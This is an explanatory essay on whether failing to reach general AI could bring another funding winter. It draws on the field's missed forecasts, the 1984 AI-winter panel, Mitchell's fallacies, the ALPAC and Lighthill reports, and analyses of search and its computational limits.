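# Could failure to reach general AI bring another funding winter?

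## What is the argument that missing general AI could end the funding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. Many of its leading figures have since described their goal as a machine with general intelligence. Governments, companies and investors have paid for much of the work, hoping to get such a machine or at least something useful on the way to it. Their funding has risen in periods of excitement and fallen afterwards. According to a familiar argument, it could fall again, and badly, because general AI will take much longer than its promoters expect and the people paying will lose patience. Sound research would then lose its funding along with the unsound.

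General AI (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions differ, and so do the targets people have set. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) includes a 1960 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. It also includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 goal for Facebook to beat human level within five to ten years at the primary human senses, among which he counted language and "general cognition". A system could plausibly meet Zuckerberg's target and still fall well short of Simon's, so two funders could look at the same machine in the same year and disagree about whether anyone had broken a promise.

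An AI winter is a fall in funding across the whole field of AI research that lasts several years. A fall confined to one line of work, such as driverless cars, is better called a "sector winter". Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes the usual signs of a winter: grants become scarce, companies shut down pilot projects, and researchers start writing "decision support" or "optimization" in their proposals instead of "AI". Winters are part of a funding cycle in which expectations push spending up and disappointment then brings it down. Senator says a boom could instead deflate slowly to a level that fits what the technology can do, or turn out to have been justified, as he thinks the internet's eventually was.

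### How to recognise a winter

The definition depends on money, but totals for a whole field are hard to assemble, especially for the early decades, so historians have often used indirect measures, which can conflict. Many accounts place a first AI winter between about 1974 and 1980. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it never happened. He notes that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Books also used the term "artificial intelligence" increasingly often over those years. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered. They had relied on large, informal grants from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and their members later wrote the memoirs. Membership is only indirect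 evidence about money, so his figures do not show that funding held up, but they do show that the field can grow while its best-known laboratories are short of money.

Indirect measures of funding agree better on the slump that began in the late 1980s, though not on its dates. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The share of New York Times articles that mentioned AI fell from 1987, was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, according to Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Mentions of AI in books had dropped to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still falling, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The journal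 *Artificial Intelligence*, however, had grown from 300 pages in 1970 to almost 2,400 in 1991, according to Bobrow's *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (1993). Papers come out well after the work is funded, so a journal can keep growing for years into a slump. The pattern also varied by country, with AI funding and publications in South Korea rising steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

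Counting uses of the term "AI" also has a weakness, because people avoid the term in bad times. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications. For the next two decades, researchers working on neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI, called their subject machine learning or something else. So a fall in the use of the term tends to overstate the fall in actual work on AI.

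Today's measures of AI activity also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, and about 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025. It cautions that volume is not quality and that organisers struggle to count people who attend online. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, but that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. Someone who looked only at migration might have concluded that American AI was in a winter when investment was booming.

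### The 1984 warning

*The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) brought the idea of an AI winter into print. It is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Business was thriving at the time, with companies setting up AI groups and start-ups selling expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the panel by reporting "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He then asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later.

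In his scenario the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large DARPA programme begun in 1983, collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". DARPA had justified the programme to Congress by its military uses. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer, also fails, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest. In the backlash that follows, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

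McDermott told the audience that "some" people already called this condition the AI Winter. He did not think the scenario, or "even a milder version of it," was very likely. He raised it so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public.

Later accounts have tended to omit that doubt. By the end of the decade the field was in a slump, which made the scenario look like a prophecy. Mitchell's shortened quotation of the passage leaves out McDermott's own estimate and replaces his mention of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "funding" in brackets. This small change matters because in the original a programme fails and the money leaves afterwards, and people disagree about whether the first leads to the second.

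The scenario also doesn't include general AI. Its failures are vehicles that do not drive, a stalled national computer project and bankrupt companies. Using it to predict what will happen if general AI fails to appear means extending it from products with fairly definite tests to a goal whose definition is still disputed.

Most of McDermott's fellow panellists expected a milder outcome than the collapse he described, although Roger Schank, also of Yale, was alarmed. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, described outcomes between uninterrupted growth and that collapse, including a return to the funding levels of four or five years earlier. He expected a shake-out among companies while government funding held steady. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested that an "AI dusk" might be coming, with a smaller and less fragile bubble, and thought the field might be better for it.

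### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning from general AI to a change of policy has five steps.

1. General AI is very hard, or at least far off.
2. Funders pay for AI because they expect general AI by some date.
3. When the date passes without it, they withdraw.
4. They withdraw from the whole field, useful work included.
5. So effort should go to present-day problems, meaning the uses and harms of AI that already exists.

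People usually treat these claims as one, but each can be false while the others are true. General AI might arrive on time, or close to it. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, cited by Mitchell, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, though respondents disagreed widely. For the argument to hold, general AI must also be far off relative to the funder's time horizon. Twenty years might be tolerable for a government laboratory but far too long for a venture capital fund.

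Funders may also be paying for something other than general AI (premise 2). At the end of the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his four-person AI group was looking for applications with "some incremental value" and not trying for a home run. A funder like him has no deadline for general AI that the field could miss. The more of the field's money comes from such funders, the less the argument applies, whatever the researchers are hoping for.

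Another panellist, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that disappointed funders would leave at all (premise 3). He had built one of the few expert systems in daily commercial use. He considered buyers who were wrong about what the programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case, he thought the buyer would end up better informed, not angry, provided that a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. An audience member objected that companies with real money at stake did have high hopes, and that nobody should dismiss the risk. McDermott's reasoning is more convincing for a buyer who ordered a modest program and got a slightly worse one than for a buyer who paid for general AI and got nothing. Even so, anyone who predicts that disappointed funders will withdraw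 has to explain why they would have no reason to stay.

The panel heard a counterexample to premise 4, that a cut would spread to the whole field. DARPA paid for research on understanding continuous speech from 1970 to 1975, came to see it as a failure and cut it severely. Ohlander, who was not there and relied on what colleagues told him, replied that most of the agency's AI programme "stayed intact", which would make this a sector winter. Whether a cut stays contained probably depends on how far the field has committed to a single method. Senator counted one paper title that mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at the same AI association's 2022 conference, and 264 in 2025.

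The last step of the argument recommends something, while the earlier steps make predictions, and it does not follow from them alone. If funders do abandon useful work along with the rest, moving researchers to useful work will not protect them unless funders also learn to distinguish it from the rest, or researchers stop promoting it as a step towards general AI.

The prediction requires all of the first four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. The overall chance of a funding winter could be higher, because money can leave a field for reasons unrelated to general AI.

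### Impossible or only late

A missed target is a stated goal that nobody has reached by its stated date. The chosen method may never be able to reach the goal, or it may reach it only after the funder has run out of patience. Another member of the 1984 audience contrasted dirigibles, which had reached a dead end, with television and the telephone system, which he said took twenty to forty years to get from the laboratory to commercial success. The question was whether AI was more like dirigibles or more like television and the telephone.

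The field's history includes both dead ends and approaches that were merely late, sometimes in the same line of research. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections, could recognise only a limited range of patterns. The original machine was a dead end, since more time would not have removed that limit. The broader approach was merely late. Networks with additional layers escape the limit, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a workable way to train them.

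Speech recognition was closer to a goal that was simply reached late. In 1984, the year of the panel, IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, according to Communications of the ACM. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. They used statistics drawn from large collections of text rather than the hand-coded knowledge that most AI language programs of the 1970s had relied on. The methods most AI researchers had been using might not have reached the goal.

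When a deadline passes without success, a funder can't tell from the miss alone whether the method cannot work or only needs more time. How much the miss should lower the funder's confidence depends on the date promised. Let *p* be the probability the funder first gave to the method working at all, and *F* the probability that, if it can work, it will have done so by the deadline. After a miss, the probability that it can still work is *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*). Suppose *p* is 50%. If the researchers had persuaded the funder that a workable method would very probably deliver in time, so that *F* is 80%, a miss cuts the probability of eventual success to about 17%. If they had been more guarded and *F* was 30%, it is still about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that promising an early date, which helps to raise money, also makes the same delay look much more like impossibility.

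Partial progress ought to help, and sometimes does. A funder who knew of IBM's overnight sentences could reasonably have guessed that faster computers would solve the rest of the problem. It is much less clear which results count as partial progress towards general AI. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of such progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

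Asking experts does not settle whether a method is late or dead either. Researchers who work on it have a reason to call it late, since their grants depend on it, and those who work on a rival method may be too quick to call it dead. In her 1983 textbook on AI, Elaine Rich spent two sentences dismissing learning programs that start from a random network, on the grounds that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper three years later.

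## Why have AI's targets so often proved harder or later than promised?

AI's best-known missed deadlines come from a talk that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957 to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music to which critics granted "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

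Simon and his co-author, Allen Newell, had some reason to be confident. With a colleague, they had written a program that proved theorems. Elsewhere, one computer played decent checkers, several could play basic chess, and a machine at the University of Illinois composed music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list and comments that the problems were evidently harder than the two men thought.

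The chess prediction came true 39 years after publication, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to date, because somebody has to decide which theorems are important and how much of the work the computer did. It had certainly come true by 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a question about Landau-Siegel zeros that number theorists had failed to answer for decades, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The other two predictions have no agreed test. A competent judge had already told Simon that the Illinois music was "aesthetically interesting", so a generous reader could call the music prediction half true when he made it.

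Some colleagues objected at once to Simon and Newell's predictions. The mathematician Richard Bellman called the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing", as Garvey recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018). Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society to developments they thought were only a decade away. Garvey thinks the predictions also helped attract military money.

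Simon's broader 1960 forecast, that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, proved wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, thinks people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some less routine problem solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs it pays to automate, and people could keep one even if machines were able to do everything, so this qualification does little to weaken the claim about ability. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another 1960 passage, in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

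Famous quotations make the early field look more uniformly optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Even the optimists had doubts. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicting in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him telling a panel that same year that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist.

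### A count of 239 promises

In December 2026, the Chinese media group Beating published a larger record on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), roughly "We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles", collects 239 public predictions and promises about AI that named a target year, the earliest from 1958. Companies and others kept 13 promises on time, 5 late and 17 in part, and had not met another 89. For the unmet promises, the median time since the promise was 3.7 times the span originally promised, so a typical three-year promise in this group was about eleven years old.

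Beating puts the share of promises kept on time at about 10%, which fits 13 out of the 124 with a listed outcome. The share would be about 5% of all 239 promises, but the other 115 presumably include many whose deadlines had not yet passed, so 10% is the fairer figure. Beating also reports that late promises took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised, but the chess prediction that opens its account took 3.9 times as long. It may have classified that prediction differently.

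The sample leans heavily on Elon Musk, who made 78 of the 239 promises, and on self-driving vehicles, the subject of 95. Musk's record does not seem to lower the overall rate much, since he kept 5 of his 78 promises on time and everyone else kept 8 of 161, but these counts don't show how many promises in each group had fallen due. A more serious worry is that the sample may over-represent failures, because journalists return to the spectacular ones, while a company that quietly ships a product on schedule leaves less of a record. People raising money are also likely to promise more than they privately expect.

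Experts with less to sell have forecast some AI abilities too late and others too early. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates experts forecast for particular abilities with the dates systems achieved them. The experts expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2026, and those came in 2022. Yet they expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about the middle of 2021, and the table still lists that as not achieved. The evidence suggests that people who announce ambitious AI products usually miss their dates, and that experts misjudge which abilities will be difficult.

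Haigh points out that forecasters in the same era were also too optimistic about the timing of progress in computer graphics, scientific computing and databases, though those fields eventually met and surpassed the forecasts. AI differed in how long its main promises stayed out of reach with the methods its leaders had chosen.

### Why search ran out of time

Many early AI programs worked by search. They started from the present situation, listed every possible next step, then every step that could follow each of those, and so on until they found a sequence that reached the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, which is called the combinatorial explosion. With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps, 27,000 of three, and 30ⁿ of *n* steps.

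How bad it is depends on how far ahead the program has to look. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, supplies two machine speeds for comparison: 1,100 chess positions per second for a program written at MIT in 1962, and 200 million per second for Deep Blue. If a machine examines one sequence in the time it takes to evaluate one position, the times are these:

| Steps ahead | Sequences to examine | At the 1962 speed | At Deep Blue's speed |
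|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 million | about 6 hours | 0.12 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | about 17,000 years | 34 days |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | about 10¹⁹ years | 55 trillion years |

Deep Blue was about 180,000 times as fast as the 1962 program. Since each extra step multiplies the work by 30, the extra speed allows only about three and a half more steps. Someone in 1962 could have foreseen the full improvement in hardware and still been badly wrong about which problems it would solve.

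In a two-player game, a program can use a method called alpha-beta pruning to skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this lets it look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. According to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, the 1996 version of Deep Blue examined 100 million positions per second and searched about nine to eleven moves ahead. At that speed, an exhaustive search to ten moves, with 30 choices per move, would have taken 68 days, so most of the saving came from skipping positions. IBM's team also built in a lot of chess knowledge: a stronger formula for judging positions, better databases of endgames and the advice of several grandmasters. Those additions helped to beat Kasparov, but an endgame database doesn't help with other problems, such as planning a journey.

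James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, made combinatorial explosion a central criticism in his 1973 report on AI. By then theorists had begun to explain why nobody had found a way around it. They call a problem NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Scheduling is a common example, because checking that a timetable has no clashes is much easier than devising one. NP-complete problems are the hardest NP problems, in that a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for every NP problem.

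Before the theory of NP-completeness, a researcher stuck on a planning problem could suppose that a clever trick would solve it quickly. Once the problem was shown to be NP-complete, any method that always solved it quickly would also have to provide a quick way to solve every other NP problem, including many that other people had been working on for years. According to Haigh, AI researchers who applied the new theory to planning, learning and game playing found NP-complete or harder problems almost everywhere. They could still make progress, but with methods that worked in some cases and failed in others.

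NP-completeness helps to explain why one general search procedure did not deliver general AI, but it is no evidence that general AI is impossible. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-complete problems don't exist. This question, known as P versus NP, dates from 1971 and was still open in late November 2026. Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026) describes how a company had more than a hundred AI agents working on it in public at that time. The results on NP-completeness also concern the worst case. A delivery firm can plan good routes every morning without a method that finds the best route for every conceivable map. People presumably get by without a fast general method for these problems too.

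### Knowledge and toy worlds

People cope with having many choices partly because they know which to ignore. Suppose that knowledge of a situation cuts the 30 choices at each step to the 3 worth considering. A search of 20 steps then involves about 3.5 billion sequences, which would take 17 seconds at Deep Blue's speed instead of 55 trillion years. Such knowledge therefore helps far more than faster hardware, but it is difficult to get into the machine.

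Language showed especially clearly that AI systems needed background knowledge. In "the children ate the biscuits because they were hungry", "they" means the children, but if "hungry" is replaced with "fresh", it means the biscuits. The two sentences have the same grammar, so readers use what they know about children and biscuits to work out what "they" means. Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how researchers in the late 1960s and 1970s came to think that even identifying the nouns and verbs in a sentence could require a vast amount of such knowledge. They shifted their effort from powerful reasoning to ways of representing knowledge.

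One response was to shrink the world until the program needed to know very little. At MIT, students of Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, built programs for "microworlds". The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. Its world was a simulation of a table, blocks of various shapes, sizes and colours, and a robot arm to stack them. A person typed commands and questions in English. SHRDLU worked out what pronouns referred to, flagged ambiguous questions and answered others about its own earlier actions. It could also handle a question about whether any object was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever it stood on.

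Researchers hoped that the same techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general, but they did not. Winograd had written a separate subroutine for each verb, which was feasible because there are few things one can do with a block. "Pick up" had one meaning on the table, but elsewhere people pick up parcels, accents, bills and bad habits, and a program needs different knowledge to understand each. The search problem also returned. If a real room allows a hundred times as many actions at each step as the table did, there are 10²⁰ times as many ten-step plans.

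SHRDLU was also weaker than it looked. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks. Anyone who extrapolated from the dialogue to the wider world, which was much harder, was starting from an inflated estimate of what the program could do.

The opposite response was to write the background knowledge down. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1983, set out to encode an encyclopaedia's worth of everyday facts so that the system could then learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that the work would take about 2,000 person-years. The collection has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling that plan, possibly because no one can build a single consistent body of everyday knowledge. People have never put much of what they know about the world into words, and they contradict some of it from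 one situation to the next.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Despite these difficulties, able people kept expecting the work to be easy, decades after the first disappointments. Mitchell attributes their optimism to four fallacies, mistaken assumptions about intelligence that make a distant goal look close.

Mitchell's first fallacy is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program counts as a step towards it. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and others later described IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in similar terms. Many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human thought. But IBM later retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian, and nobody extended it into a general intelligence. GPT-3 supports Mitchell's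 argument less well, since its successors can do a much wider range of things. A narrow success can turn out to be a step towards something general, but nobody can tell at the time whether it is one, or how many steps remain.

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and that what is hard for people will be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or checkers than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine perception and movement than deliberate reasoning. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what goes on in that second. The table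 in Asterisk supports her, since laundry fell behind the forecasts and programming ran ahead of them. It also shows that the fallacy can make forecasts too pessimistic about desk work, an effect people seldom mention.

The third of Mitchell's four fallacies is the use of wishful mnemonics, names that credit a program with more than it does. Drew McDermott, who opened the 1984 panel on AI winter, coined the phrase in 1976. He criticized programmers for calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and suggested they call it "G0034", so that they would have to demonstrate the understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests, such as the widely used General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on tests like it, news outlets reported that machines understood language better than humans did, although a program could do well by exploiting statistical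 shortcuts in the questions. This may be the most damaging of the four fallacies for funders, because it distorts the evidence they would use to check progress.

The last is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, and could therefore run without a body on any sufficiently powerful computer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reasoned that hardware engineers would close the gap between the brain's trillions of connections and the billions in the largest networks. Mitchell answers with research on embodied cognition, which ties abstract concepts to perception, action and emotion. This is the weakest of her explanations for missed targets. She shows that the assumption is common and that some cognitive scientists reject it, but not that any particular project failed because it lacked a body. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are evidence against this explanation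 for at least one kind of intellectual work.

All four fallacies make general AI seem closer than it is, which is the error Mitchell set out to explain in 2021. She does not measure how much each one contributes, or how often people who avoided them made better forecasts.

### Did mathematics make the failures inevitable?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar offer a more ambitious explanation in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (June 2026). They argue that the leading methods before each slump had run into mathematically precise limits, which they sort into three kinds. A representational limit means that the method cannot express the right answer. A computational limit means that it can express the answer but cannot find it in a feasible time. A statistical limit means that there are too few examples to guarantee that what the system has learned will hold for new cases. They say a method is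 in a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits apply at once, given realistic amounts of data and computing power.

Their example of a representational limit is the single-layer perceptron, which cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ (each 0 or 1) by weights, adds a constant, and answers yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. The answer must be no when both inputs are off, so *b* is zero or less. It must be yes when only one is on, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are both positive. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*, which is at least zero. Any weights and constant that get these three cases right therefore make the perceptron wrongly answer yes when both inputs are on.

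For the computational kind, they cite Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a tiny network, with two hidden units and one output, can fit a given set of examples. For the statistical kind, they estimate that a network with 10,000 weights would have needed roughly 32 million labelled examples before classical theory could guarantee that its error on new cases was within five percentage points of its training error. Nobody in the 1980s had that much data.

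Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar call such limits necessary but never sufficient for the kind of collapse seen in past winters, and allow that economics, hardware and institutions can also matter. They are surely right that the limits are not sufficient, because a system can meet a promised target without solving the underlying problem perfectly. Chess has about 10¹²³ possible games by their estimate, the same number as in 1957, yet a computer became champion because winning a match does not require examining them all.

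Their claim that winters require such limits has much less evidence behind it. It rests on two episodes, and Haigh's membership figures cast doubt on whether the first was a winter. Supporting the claim would also require checking that the limits were present whenever funding fell. The claim also concerns the collapse of a dominant method, so even if it is true, a government could still cut AI funding while the methods were working well.

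The formal result built on the two-out-of-three rule doesn't need two limits. It concludes only that a method in the winter regime must have at least one of three defects: errors it cannot remove, infeasible training, or empty guarantees. Any one of the three limits already produces one of those defects. On a strict reading, the rule might also put today's neural networks in a winter regime in the middle of a boom, because they are still hard to train in the worst case and, as the paper acknowledges, classical guarantees for deep networks are mostly empty. The paper responds that training works in practice and that performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. That is reasonable, but it means a funder can't tell whether the limits constrain a method until it is clear whether the method works, and funders want to know beforehand.

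The theorems also fit the history only loosely. Most of them concern neural networks, but the money of the 1980s went mainly into expert systems, and the leading AI textbooks of the time barely mentioned networks. The paper gives a rough worst case for expert systems, in which the number of combinations of conditions to check doubles with each new fact, but says the real figure depends on the program.

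## Did missed targets cause the funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s?

Histories of AI trace the field's first period of reduced funding to a 1966 report on machine translation, a 1973 report on British AI, an American law on military research, and the end of a speech recognition programme. Missed targets caused these cuts only if the funders wanted particular results, saw researchers fail to deliver them, and withdrew for that reason. The four cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

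### Machine translation

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American military agencies paid for much of the research that followed. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel set up by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA to investigate progress, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that American funding then dried up, though he gives no figure for the loss.

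This case comes closest to fitting the argument. Researchers missed the date by which they had promised a useful product, and the sponsors left. But the comparison with human translators may have mattered as much as the delay. A sponsor who can get better translations from people for less money has a reason to stop funding the research even if it is on schedule.

The cut also affected only one line of research, which makes it a sector winter. In the same year, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI centre that became one of ARPA's four main AI laboratories, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of American government funding. Some of the ideas survived too. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) that machine translation had failed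 as technology but was not intellectually worthless. Its researchers had learned to analyse grammar and meaning together, and to use rules of thumb to shorten searches through large stores of word meanings. Needham thought AI researchers were wrong to treat such ideas as their own inventions.

### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill, who had no background in AI, spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and charged for 39 days' work, according to archive papers cited in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020). He submitted his report in 1972, and the Council published it the following year with replies from four researchers but without his comments on particular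 British projects.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, for advanced automation, covered machines that would replace people at specific tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating, assembling products or working out chemical structures. Category C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models that scientists could test against data from neurobiology and psychology. Category B, which he called both the "bridge" between A and C and "building robots", covered programs and devices that imitated a human ability, such as playing chess or stacking toy blocks, without doing a useful job.

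Lighthill thought categories A and C deserved support, although both had disappointed people, because each had a purpose that outsiders could check. Industry could compare an automated system from category A with the best conventional engineering, and biologists could compare a model from category C with experiments. The conventional standard could be hard to meet, since engineers using classical control methods had already built a system that landed aircraft more reliably than pilots did. But category A also had DENDRAL, a program that inferred a compound's structure from laboratory measurements. Lighthill attributed its success to the detailed chemistry that its developers had built in.

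He saw no such case for category B. He thought it was worth funding only if it helped A and C, and he found that it had not helped them enough. Its programs worked when people had supplied detailed knowledge of a small artificial world, and he expected attempts to extend them to fail because of combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed to him "as remote as ever".

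General AI was directly at issue in Lighthill's report, unlike in the other three cases, but the deadlines he discussed for it had not yet passed. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He discounted these forecasts because people who had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 now admitted that their early hopes had failed. He treated past misses as evidence about the researchers' judgement rather than as broken promises to be punished. His caution about these forecasts proved right, since nobody built such a system in the twentieth century.

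#### The replies

Donald Michie, who had founded the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, answered that Lighthill had misunderstood what the robots were for. Michie saw them as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still primitive, much as aeronautical engineers use wind tunnels to test their theories. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, he argued, is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions and had listed them as sources only because he had read their work.

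John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, made a similar objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He said the three categories left no room for AI's main scientific aim of studying how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether the solver is a person or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He thought the landing system was a poor comparison because radio signals guided it to a straight, clear runway, whereas landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI. He added that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it.

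McCarthy nevertheless conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and had been wrong. He wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. This complaint weakens his own defence, because if AI is a science with its own aims, a funder can't judge it by its products alone. The funder needs some other sign of progress, and papers like those don't provide one.

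Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted B to stand for "basic" research and argued that A and C would run short of ideas and trained people without it. But he considered much of the British work about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh alongside Michie, largely agreed with Lighthill. This disagreement among researchers presumably made it easier for the Council to act on the report.

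#### What the archives add

Lighthill's disappointment with AI may not have been the only reason for his report's conclusions. Agar, a historian who worked through Lighthill's and Michie's papers, argues that the Council steered Lighthill at the outset, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the Council was worried both about results that fell short of promises and about the price of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. Members of Michie's department were also quarrelling over administration and access to equipment. Haigh makes the strongest claim, that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

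If Haigh is right, missed targets gave the Council a respectable reason for cuts it already wanted to make. They could also have been part of why it wanted those cuts, since unmet promises make an expensive computer harder to justify. The archives show that cost and personal conflict mattered too, but not that the Council would have cut a laboratory that was meeting its forecasts.

Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was tightly coupled to practical problems. He might therefore have objected to category B even if its researchers had met every forecast. His treatment of SHRDLU, the blocks-world program, supports this reading. He praised Winograd's thesis as exceptional but saw its main value in the psychology of language, which belonged to category C. However, Michie's work was more practical than category B suggests. Agar notes an earlier historian's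 observation that Michie favoured projects with possible industrial uses and had helped to start a company selling his department's software.

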